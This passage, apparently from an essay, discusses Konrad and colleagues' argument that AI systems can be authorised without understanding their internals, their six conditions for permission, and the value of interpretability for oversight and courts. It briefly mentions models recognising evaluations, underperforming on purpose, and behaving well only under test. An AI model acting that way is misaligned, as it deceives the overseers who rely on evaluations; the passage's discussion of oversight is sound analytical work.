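Konrad and colleagues object to making this evidence decisive at all. They accept that it can expose faults that other tests miss. What they call the open-box fallacy is the belief that people must understand a system's internals before they can safely authorise its use. A hospital doesn't need a theory of a surgeon's brain. It relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, legal liability and the power to withdraw permission. They propose six conditions for using an AI system in a sensitive field:

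- the permission covers a specific use
- others can check the outputs independently
- someone monitors performance after release
- a named party is accountable
- affected people can appeal
- the authority can withdraw permission under rules set beforehand

A system that fails any one of these should not get permission, however well it does on the others.

This seems right for the coding agent, because an overseer can rerun the tests to find out whether the code works, without any theory of the agent. The comparison with surgeons is weaker where nobody can check the output, or where a system behaves well only because it detects signs of a test. Evidence from inside the model could be much more useful in those cases. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models can recognise evaluations and deliberately underperform in them. They propose using more varied evaluators, but this may not help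 if the model can recognise all of them.

Being able to inspect a system's reasoning could also help courts, because legal responsibility often depends on why someone acted and what they knew. If a coding agent ships faulty software that causes someone a loss, a reliable record of the agent's reasons could help a court decide whether the developer, the company that deployed it or the person who gave the instructions is responsible. But a motive invented by a verbalizer could do harm in court, where it might look like direct evidence of intent. Konrad and colleagues point out that people can already receive reasons and contest decisions without access to a system's internals, for example when a lender has to explain a refusal. In the case of the faulty software, the test log and the instructions would usually be better evidence than a verbalizer's account of what the agent intended.
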